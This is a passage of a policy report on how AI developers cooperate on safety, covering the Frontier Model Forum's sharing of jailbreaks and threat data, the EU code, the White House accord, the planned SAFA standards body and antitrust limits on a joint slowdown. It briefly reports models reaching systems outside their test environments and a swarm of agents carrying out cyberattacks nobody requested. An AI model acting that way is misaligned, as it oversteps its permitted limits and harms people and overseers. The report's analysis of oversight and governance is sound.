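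High participation also doesn't prove that a programme works. Responsible Care covered most of the chemical industry's output, yet its members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Andrew King, who co-wrote the study, argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members with outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they also need impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. INPO fits this description well, but the disappointing results of chemical industry certification suggest that checks do little if their results have few consequences.

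Three cases are too few to show which factor matters most. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counted only 27 INPO members. Regulation limited competition between them, and they shared liability for accidents and saved money by running their plants better. Any of these conditions could explain why everyone joined. A chemical or DNA company could copy INPO's inspections and secret grades, but not these conditions.

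New reactor companies may soon provide a better test. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. An accident at any of them would damage the whole industry, but concern for a shared reputation evidently hasn't been enough to get most of them to join so far. Place says that newcomers worry about protecting their designs, and INPO is signing confidentiality agreements with some of them. Aalo Atomics told Camacho that it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors.

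Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have little to inspect yet. Oklo, another company in the pilot, hopes to join INPO's supplier program soon. Insurers already consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. If the newcomers sign up only when they need insurance or a license, that would strongly suggest that the older utilities stay in INPO more because of insurers and regulators than for fear of another Three Mile Island.

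## Which AI developers have joined safety bodies, and which have stayed out?

AI developers face the same attackers as one another, as banks do, but their products can also harm people who never bought them, as a chemical plant can. A company whose chatbot gives a stranger useful advice on hacking a hospital may not lose a single customer over it. Developers have responded to these dangers with four main arrangements:

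- The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Its members share safety and security information about frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time.
- The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.
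- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page pledge from September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI.)
- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027.

The table shows where the main developers stood. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to Congress in June 2026 by the Forum's executive director, names the Forum's six members. The EU column follows the European Commission's list of August 2025. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies that signed the accord, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The last column is based on press coverage that began with The Information's *Google, OpenAI and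 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

| Developer | Forum (June 2026) | EU code (August 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) | SAFA (plans, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Signed | Signed | Planning it |
| Google | Founder | Signed | Signed | Planning it |
| OpenAI | Founder | Signed | Signed | Planning it |
| Microsoft | Founder | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Not among the planners |
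| Amazon | Member since 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Not among the planners |
| Meta | Member since 2024 | Refused | Signed | Probably outside at first |
| xAI | Not a member | Signed one chapter of three | Signed | Not among the planners |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Not on the list | Signed | Not among the planners |
| Mistral | Not a member | Signed | Did not sign | Probably outside at first |
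| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | Not members | Not on the list | Did not sign | Probably outside at first |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column, and only the Chinese developers appear in none. The rest appear in some columns but not others. Meta refused the EU code but has belonged to the Forum since May 2024, when it joined with Amazon. Microsoft helped found the Forum and signed the EU code but not the accord.

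Microsoft doesn't seem to object to voluntary pledges in general. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the company agreed to the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others. The ten principles for responsible AI development grew out of a meeting with King Charles two months earlier.

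A pledge with few requirements can also attract companies that join hardly anything else. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's founders wanted it to help companies share safety information from the start, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. In the meantime, the Forum briefed researchers at other member companies on material that one member was publishing, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

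The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and the usual threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

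Banks and software makers already exchange information similar to reports on vulnerabilities and threats. A report on capabilities is more sensitive, because competitors can learn from it how good a model is. Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks. Other developers would want to know, since their own models may soon be able to do the same, but they would also learn that a competitor is ahead and roughly by how much. Members would probably share jailbreaks more readily than findings like this.

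The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients to using what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a competitor's report to test its own models, improve its defenses or plan for incidents. It may also use the report to create training data, as long as the aim is to close a known safety gap. It clearly could not use the report in an advertisement about how easily the competitor's model can be tricked.

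Such limits are hard to enforce. A researcher who has read how a competitor's model behaves can't forget it when returning to other work, and nobody outside the company would notice if that knowledge influenced a product.

So far the exchange includes only the six members. Keeping the group small reduces the risk of leaks and makes it easier to see who never contributes. But a jailbreak that works on Google's model may also work on xAI's or Mistral's, and those companies don't get the warning. The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

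According to the Forum's membership page, as reproduced on Longterm Wiki, a member must publicly acknowledge AI's safety risks and disclose how it evaluates and reduces them. It must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. Members commit to at least three years of funding and participation. This long commitment should discourage free-riding, as in the repeated game.

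xAI could probably meet some of these conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts it among five developers that have published safety frameworks, which are documents on how a company will handle dangerous capabilities. xAI doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it isn't in the Forum.

### Has the sharing worked?

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, and that this had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. In May it said the sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The second claim is much stronger, but the Forum offered no new evidence for it.

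There is some sign that companies are sharing useful material with each other. Members used it to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The guidance and data would be hard to produce without real examples.

Outsiders can't check much else. The Forum's announcements don't give the number of warnings, how many of the six members sent any, how long a warning takes to arrive, or any minimum contribution. The totals for AIS, the US government's exchange, also looked impressive, although very few participants contributed. The Forum is probably doing better because it is much smaller and its members know far more about the subject, but one or two companies could still be supplying nearly everything.

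The Forum has good reason to keep the warnings secret, since attackers could use a working jailbreak. It could still publish counts of the warnings without revealing their contents.

### Why developers warn each other about copied models

In 2026 developers also shared information about rivals that copy their models through distillation (training a model on another's answers). Distillation has many legitimate uses, and developers often distill their own models, but they object to competitors doing it on an industrial scale and against the terms of service. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published warnings about this in February 2026.

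Most of the developers suspected of training their models on the answers of American models are Chinese. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, many people suspected it had learned from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The US Treasury Secretary said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American developers' work. The suspicion about Kimi K3 was unproven, and some people thought Moonshot might instead have obtained restricted chips.

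Sharing warnings about model copying is more worthwhile than sharing warnings about most other threats because, unlike a bank's warning about a fake invoice, it also protects the sender. If Anthropic blocks a network of fake accounts, the copier can move on to OpenAI's model and produce a cheap copy that competes with both companies. Anthropic is therefore better off if OpenAI blocks the same network, even if OpenAI never shares a warning in return.

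Suppose a warning costs a developer 3 to share, as in the ten-firm example, and stops a copy that would have cost each of six developers, including the sender, 4 in lost sales. The sender spends 3 and saves 4, gaining 1, while the group saves 24. Sharing is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and the group doesn't need a quota or much trust to sustain it.

The incentive is weaker for a developer of open models. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the developer has already given away most of what someone copying the model would want.

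Distillation is also a safety problem, Meserole told Congress, because it transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, so a copy can help attackers whose requests the original would refuse. This matters because the Forum's agreement allows members to use information only for safety and security, though blocking copiers also protects their sales. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, so members' lawyers are evidently unsure what the law allows.

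Cooperation of this kind is therefore weak evidence that developers will share more awkward information. A company that reports fake accounts is disclosing someone else's misconduct, while one that reports its own model escaping from a test is disclosing its own failure, more like the bank's ignored alarm.

### How Hassabis's proposal turned into SAFA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees US stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

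Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes how the proposed body would work. At first, developers would voluntarily give it their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States. Most of the body's board would be independent. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

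The timing would have made a 30-day test with known rules look attractive. In June the US government had used an export control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis also expected companies to want the label, because being tested would show that a developer mattered.

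Many of his competitors liked the idea. According to Kahn, Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred something stricter, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.

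*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the White House was considering a body under the SEC, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

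OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working together. Nine days later The Information reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the promises that each company has already made into specific practices
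- deciding who is qualified to audit a model or a company

The planners hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, a US government center, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up. The planners were also looking for a chief executive, and 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026.

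SAFA would be much weaker than what Hassabis had in mind. US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. But an AI developer could ignore SAFA and keep selling its model. Stan notes that the plans didn't include any enforcement powers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had similarly objected that the original proposal needed a clear path from voluntary to compulsory testing. It is hard to see what that path would be without the government.

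Even legal powers don't guarantee strict supervision. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it didn't label any in the first year, according to a consulting firm's research that Kahn cites. The firm thought at least 13 deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

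### Would SAFA keep competitors out?

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside SAFA's first round of assessments. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough, and SAFA would set that threshold. Some people in the industry worry that this would create a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in the rules.

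On September 13, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but disputes who writes them, "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has an obvious interest in the matter because Cohere competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Cohere also signed the EU code, so it doesn't oppose all safety rules.

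The cost of meeting standards could hurt small developers. If testing and auditing a model costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. The start-up may also have fewer other products to sell while it waits for the results.

The design of the rules could matter even more. A standard might require developers to watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users. That is sensible for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, but a company that lets people download its model can't comply. The rule would exclude open models even if nobody intended it to. VirusTotal's contribution rule had a similar flaw at first.

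Other critics fear the opposite, that an industry body would be too soft on the companies that fund it. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Both complaints could be valid, because three companies could easily write rules that they already follow and that others would struggle to meet.

Companies outside SAFA would at first lose little besides influence, because they could still release whatever they liked. They would face a real barrier if large customers, insurers or the government started to demand SAFA's approval. Those demands would also give SAFA some force. INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, gets much of its authority this way. It is difficult to give SAFA force without creating a barrier for outsiders, though independent directors and a seat for smaller developers would help. Hassabis's original plan included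 independent directors and representatives of open-source developers, but the reports on SAFA don't show whether the planners kept them.

Leaving out open models would also weaken SAFA's protection, because an attacker could use an open model that SAFA had not assessed. Hassabis warned that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, and that no government could then control them.

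### What Meta and xAI rejected in the EU code

The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs it must assess large-scale risks throughout a model's life, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

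In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond what the AI Act required, and would hold back European companies that wanted to build on frontier models. He also said that more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses had asked the Commission to delay the law.

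Meta's reasons for refusing to sign the code had some basis, but other companies with the same worries signed. Mistral did so even though its head was among those who had asked for a delay. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. That might suit a company that wants to argue about what the law means, but one that prefers a settled checklist is better off signing.

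xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far. This is the opposite of what one might guess from its absence from the Forum. xAI accepted the part of the code with the most demanding safety rules and turned down the parts that deal with training data and documentation.

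In September 2026, Zuckerberg made the broader argument that commercial incentives were enough to make companies develop AI safely. His argument is much stronger when the harm falls on a company's customers than when it falls on strangers. If a company's AI agent deletes customers' files, the customers will leave, and the company will fix the problem without prompting from a standards body. A company whose model helps somebody design a virus might lose customers because of the scandal, but, as with the chemical company that skipped its repair, its losses would be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else.

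Huang's objection was different. He doubted the danger itself, and said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and "not grounded on science".

### Why they signed the White House accord

All three of these companies signed the accord, Meta and Nvidia within weeks of objecting to new safety measures. Under its terms, as Mascellino describes them, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider checks it again. A committee of independent directors oversees everything and makes sure problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

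The accord differs from the other arrangements mainly in what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

| Arrangement | Main demands | Who checks | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | A published approach to risk, power to delay a release, three years' commitment | Not public | Not public |
| EU code | Risk assessment, security, incident reports, transparency, a copyright policy | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
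| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | The company's own auditors and directors | No legal penalty |
| SAFA (planned) | Testing before release, incident reports, audits to a common standard | Approved auditors, perhaps SAFA itself | Undecided |

Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company decides how strict its controls should be and presumably picks its own outside auditor, since the accord creates no body to approve one. Meta, for example, would still meet its commitment if a lenient auditor reviewed its controls.

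Meta also had more influence over this text than over the others. According to Stan, Zuckerberg reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself. Kaplan complained that officials demanded too much in the EU code, and a company can avoid such demands by writing the rules itself.

SAFA may have been another reason. The accord came five days after news of the three companies' plan, and its promise to meet regularly and set standards overlaps with much of that plan. Meta, xAI and Nvidia would have the same standing in those meetings as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Zuckerberg expected an industry standard to emerge, it made sense to create a forum where Meta could help write it. This is speculation, but it fits his opposition to the earlier plan for a public-private regulator.

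The official explanation was public trust. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This fits his view that commercial incentives are enough, because a frightened public buys less and votes for stricter laws. People had reason to worry, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The chemical industry had a similar motive when it started Responsible Care after Bhopal.

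xAI's reasons are harder to establish. Musk had publicly supported a slower pace of development two weeks earlier, and had spoken well of Hassabis's proposal, so he may simply have agreed with the accord. Political pressure could have played a part for any of the six, since it is awkward to refuse a president in front of cameras. But Microsoft and Amazon managed it, and neither company's reason is clear.

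The accord could still change how these companies behave. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A company that took the accord seriously would at least have to get truly independent audits. SAFA's list of qualified auditors would make those audits more valuable, so the accord and SAFA could support each other.

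### When would developers cooperate?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) predates all of these bodies. It argues that competition can lead developers to spend less on safety than they would all like, and identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely. These conditions correspond to the chances and payoffs in the restraint game.

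| Condition | In the restraint game |
|---|---|
| High trust | A high chance that the others hold back |
| Shared upside | The payoff when all four firms hold back (4) is larger |
| Low exposure | The payoff for holding back while another firm races (0) is larger |
| Low advantage | The payoff for racing alone (6) is smaller |
| Shared downside | The payoff when every firm races (2) is smaller |

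The conditions can make up for one another. When a firm got 3 instead of 6 from racing alone, it needed to be at least two thirds sure that the others would hold back. If a firm that holds back while the others race gets 1.5 instead of 0, perhaps because cautious customers stay loyal to it, it needs to be only one third sure. So developers that don't trust each other much might still cooperate if being let down does them little harm.

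The Forum fits these conditions well. Its secrecy and limits on use reduce what a member can lose by sharing. Distillation adds a shared downside, since a successful copy hurts every American developer that sells access to its models. The Forum has also put more than $10 million into safety research, and Askell and colleagues recommend joint research of this kind as a way to build cooperation.

The conditions also help explain SAFA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together in the Forum since 2023, which should have built some trust, and after June 2026 each had reason to fear a sudden government order. xAI has less basis for trust, because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Developers of open models would be more exposed, because if they delayed a release for testing while others didn't, they could lose users and have no other product to win them back.

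Microsoft's absence from SAFA's planners is harder to explain, because it helped found the Forum, and both Nadella and the head of its AI division endorsed Hassabis's proposal. The other three may not have asked it, or it may have wanted the version with government oversight. With only about ten developers and no measurements of trust or exposure, one could find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern of membership.

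The accord doesn't really test the theory, because a firm that cooperates in the restraint game gives up something its competitors could take. A company can sign the accord and still release its next model on schedule and share nothing. The theory would apply if an auditor told a signatory to postpone a model while its competitors went ahead.

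## Does antitrust law prevent AI developers from coordinating on safety?

AI developers that want to jointly hold back new models have to discuss release dates with their competitors. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from settling such things among themselves. It is much more tolerant of other kinds of cooperation, so whether it prevents coordination on safety depends on what the developers agree to do.

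### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban almost any business deal, so courts divide agreements into two groups.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors outright, or *per se*, because these nearly always harm customers. Competitors may not fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, whatever their reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of two developers that promise not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can afford safety research, which would still be price fixing.

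Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on how many players may take the field. That limits how each team competes, but without common rules there would be no games to sell.

A plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement, and a company that pauses on its own hasn't agreed to anything. Courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch one another and act alike. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will too. Doing this without any understanding between them would probably be legal.

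The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $10 and won their case, the companies they sued would owe them $300 million.

### From attack data to an agreed slowdown

The legal risk rises as cooperation moves from exchanging warnings to limiting what companies build.

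| What developers agree to do | Likely treatment | What adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share attack data | Largely exempt under the 2015 sharing law, otherwise the rule of reason | Including prices, customer details or release dates |
| Set a common safety test | Rule of reason | Designing the test to keep competitors out |
| Refuse to release models that fail it | Unclear | Promising one another to refuse, instead of deciding separately |
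| Slow development | Possibly illegal outright | Firm commitments, inspections and penalties |

A warning about hackers trying to steal a model's weights fits the 2015 sharing law well. A report that a company's own model has learned to make weapons fits less well, because it may not describe a cyberattack. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers safety research exchanged between developers, but in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

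In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased ones. They also had a commercial reason not to share unreleased models, since doing so would show a competitor what was coming.

The third activity, withholding models that fail a safety test, is the hardest to classify under antitrust law. If developers share a test and each decides for itself not to release a model that fails, they have agreed only on the test. If they promise one another not to release failing models, they have agreed to limit what they sell, although a court might see a narrow promise of this kind as a safety standard. A promise that everyone will stop when one company's model fails is legally much riskier because it also holds back models that passed.

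Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme of that last kind. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once the developer has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk.
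- The developers sign a contract with one another. A court could well condemn this outright.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem disappears.

Companies can't easily design a pause that avoids antitrust risk, because the features that make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement. In the four-firm restraint game, a firm did better by holding back only if it was at least about 87% sure that each of the others would too. Written commitments, inspections and penalties could provide that confidence. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies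 had agreed and on what terms.

### Why safety is a weak defense

A developer accused of agreeing to slow down would argue that it was trying to prevent a disaster. That defense is irrelevant if the court condemns the agreement outright, and it may not help much even under the rule of reason, because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

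The society's code of ethics banned engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry can't justify restricting competition by arguing that it is too dangerous in its own case.

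If developers defended an agreement to stop racing by saying that racing is dangerous, their argument would be very close to the engineers'. A developer would do better to argue that its agreement helps competition. For example, a common test might give hospitals the confidence to buy AI products they would otherwise avoid, and let them compare developers on safety.

This defense works best when unsafe products harm the people who buy them. Customers may not pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone make a virus, so the harms that firms have the least commercial reason to prevent are also the hardest to cite in their defense. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on third parties. That is possible, but a company's lawyer would take a large risk by relying on it.

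### From Amodei's essay to a lawsuit

In June 2026, Felstead discussed an essay by Anthropic on AI systems that design their own successors, in which the company raised the idea of a joint pause. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argued that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

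Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, to check whether the developers kept their safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

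He acknowledged that some of the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A US waiver would not resolve the antitrust question abroad, and in Europe there is nobody to ask for one (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

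OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the same day that his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later he added that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. He also stressed that pacing is different from stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

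On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (better known as xAI) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are AI users from California and Florida, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They also want to represent other customers, and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

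### How strong is the case?

The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They rely almost entirely on executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance and Lehane's statement as confirmation.

They also use the request for a waiver against the companies. They argue that if Amodei thought coordination needed a waiver, he knew it might be illegal, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows OpenAI went ahead anyway. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because the engineers' case made a sincere motive a poor defense.

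The weakest part of the antitrust case is the evidence of an agreement. Altman promised to match Anthropic on letting in evaluators, which doesn't limit what a company sells. Nobody named a model to delay or a pace to keep. Amodei wrote that coordination on pace would need government help, which may suggest that he hadn't yet agreed to it.

The talks that Lehane confirmed may not help the plaintiffs much either. They led to the plans for SAFA, the proposed standards body, and courts normally judge common standards under the rule of reason. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not Musk's company, SpaceXAI, so the claim against it looks especially weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, but publicly approving of an idea falls well short of joining a conspiracy.

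Damages would also be hard to prove. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible victims as paid subscribers, who would have to show that they got less for their money. They sued six days after the essay appeared, when a slowdown could hardly have affected any product. But they can seek an order against future harm without proving past losses.

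The companies still have reason to worry. If the judge lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including any notes from the weeks of talks. A single email about delaying a release could matter more than all the public statements. No ruling appears to have been reported so far.

### How officials responded

Gold (2026) reported in mid-September that senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

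FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, whose agency enforces antitrust law, questioned AI companies' sincerity on September 15, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies were asking Washington for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits among themselves.

The two requests can be consistent, since a company that wants everyone to slow down might prefer a law but ask for an exemption in the meantime. Still, Ferguson had reason to be suspicious, because an exemption would let the companies set limits that regulation would leave to the government.

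Ferguson isn't against all cooperation between competitors. In December 2024 the two antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on the subject, which dated from 2000, and he voted against the withdrawal.

The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", business slang for building a barrier against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

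Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition depends on which developers it covers. If only the most advanced companies slow down, everyone else can catch up. Anthropic says it prefers this version. If smaller developers have to slow down too, the leaders keep their lead and can charge for their current models for longer.

Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" gave critics grounds to object. Karpf points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf accepts that competition between AI companies is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

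This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. A slowdown could be good for both Anthropic and the public, and a company in the lead has more to give up by stopping than one that has fallen behind. But regulators can't base an exemption on a guess about one executive's motives, because his successors and competitors could use it too.

### Asking first, or registering

Companies can reduce their legal risk without an antitrust exemption, for example by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. The companies describe what they plan to do, and the department says that it doesn't currently intend to sue, says that it will, or declines to state its intentions.

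A favorable letter helps, but it only describes the department's present intentions, which can change, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead wrote in 2025 that developers didn't seem to have requested one. He suggested they feared the department would decline to answer, leaving them with more uncertainty and perhaps an investigation. After the "moat-digging" remark, few lawyers would expect a favorable letter about a slowdown. A letter about a common test seems easier to get, since the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves.

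The other way is to register under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the source of the membership notices discussed earlier. Courts must judge registered research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. Registration also removes triple damages, which would cut the award in the ten-million-subscriber example from $300 million to $100 million. A venture that wins in court may also recover its legal fees.

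The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. Developers could probably use it to design common tests or to practice attacks on one another's models. The testing association MLCommons already files notices under the act. Felstead warns that the protection may not extend to informal arrangements, so developers would need a formal contract.

The act wouldn't protect an agreed slowdown. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, and Felstead concludes that this rules out a joint pause. He proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

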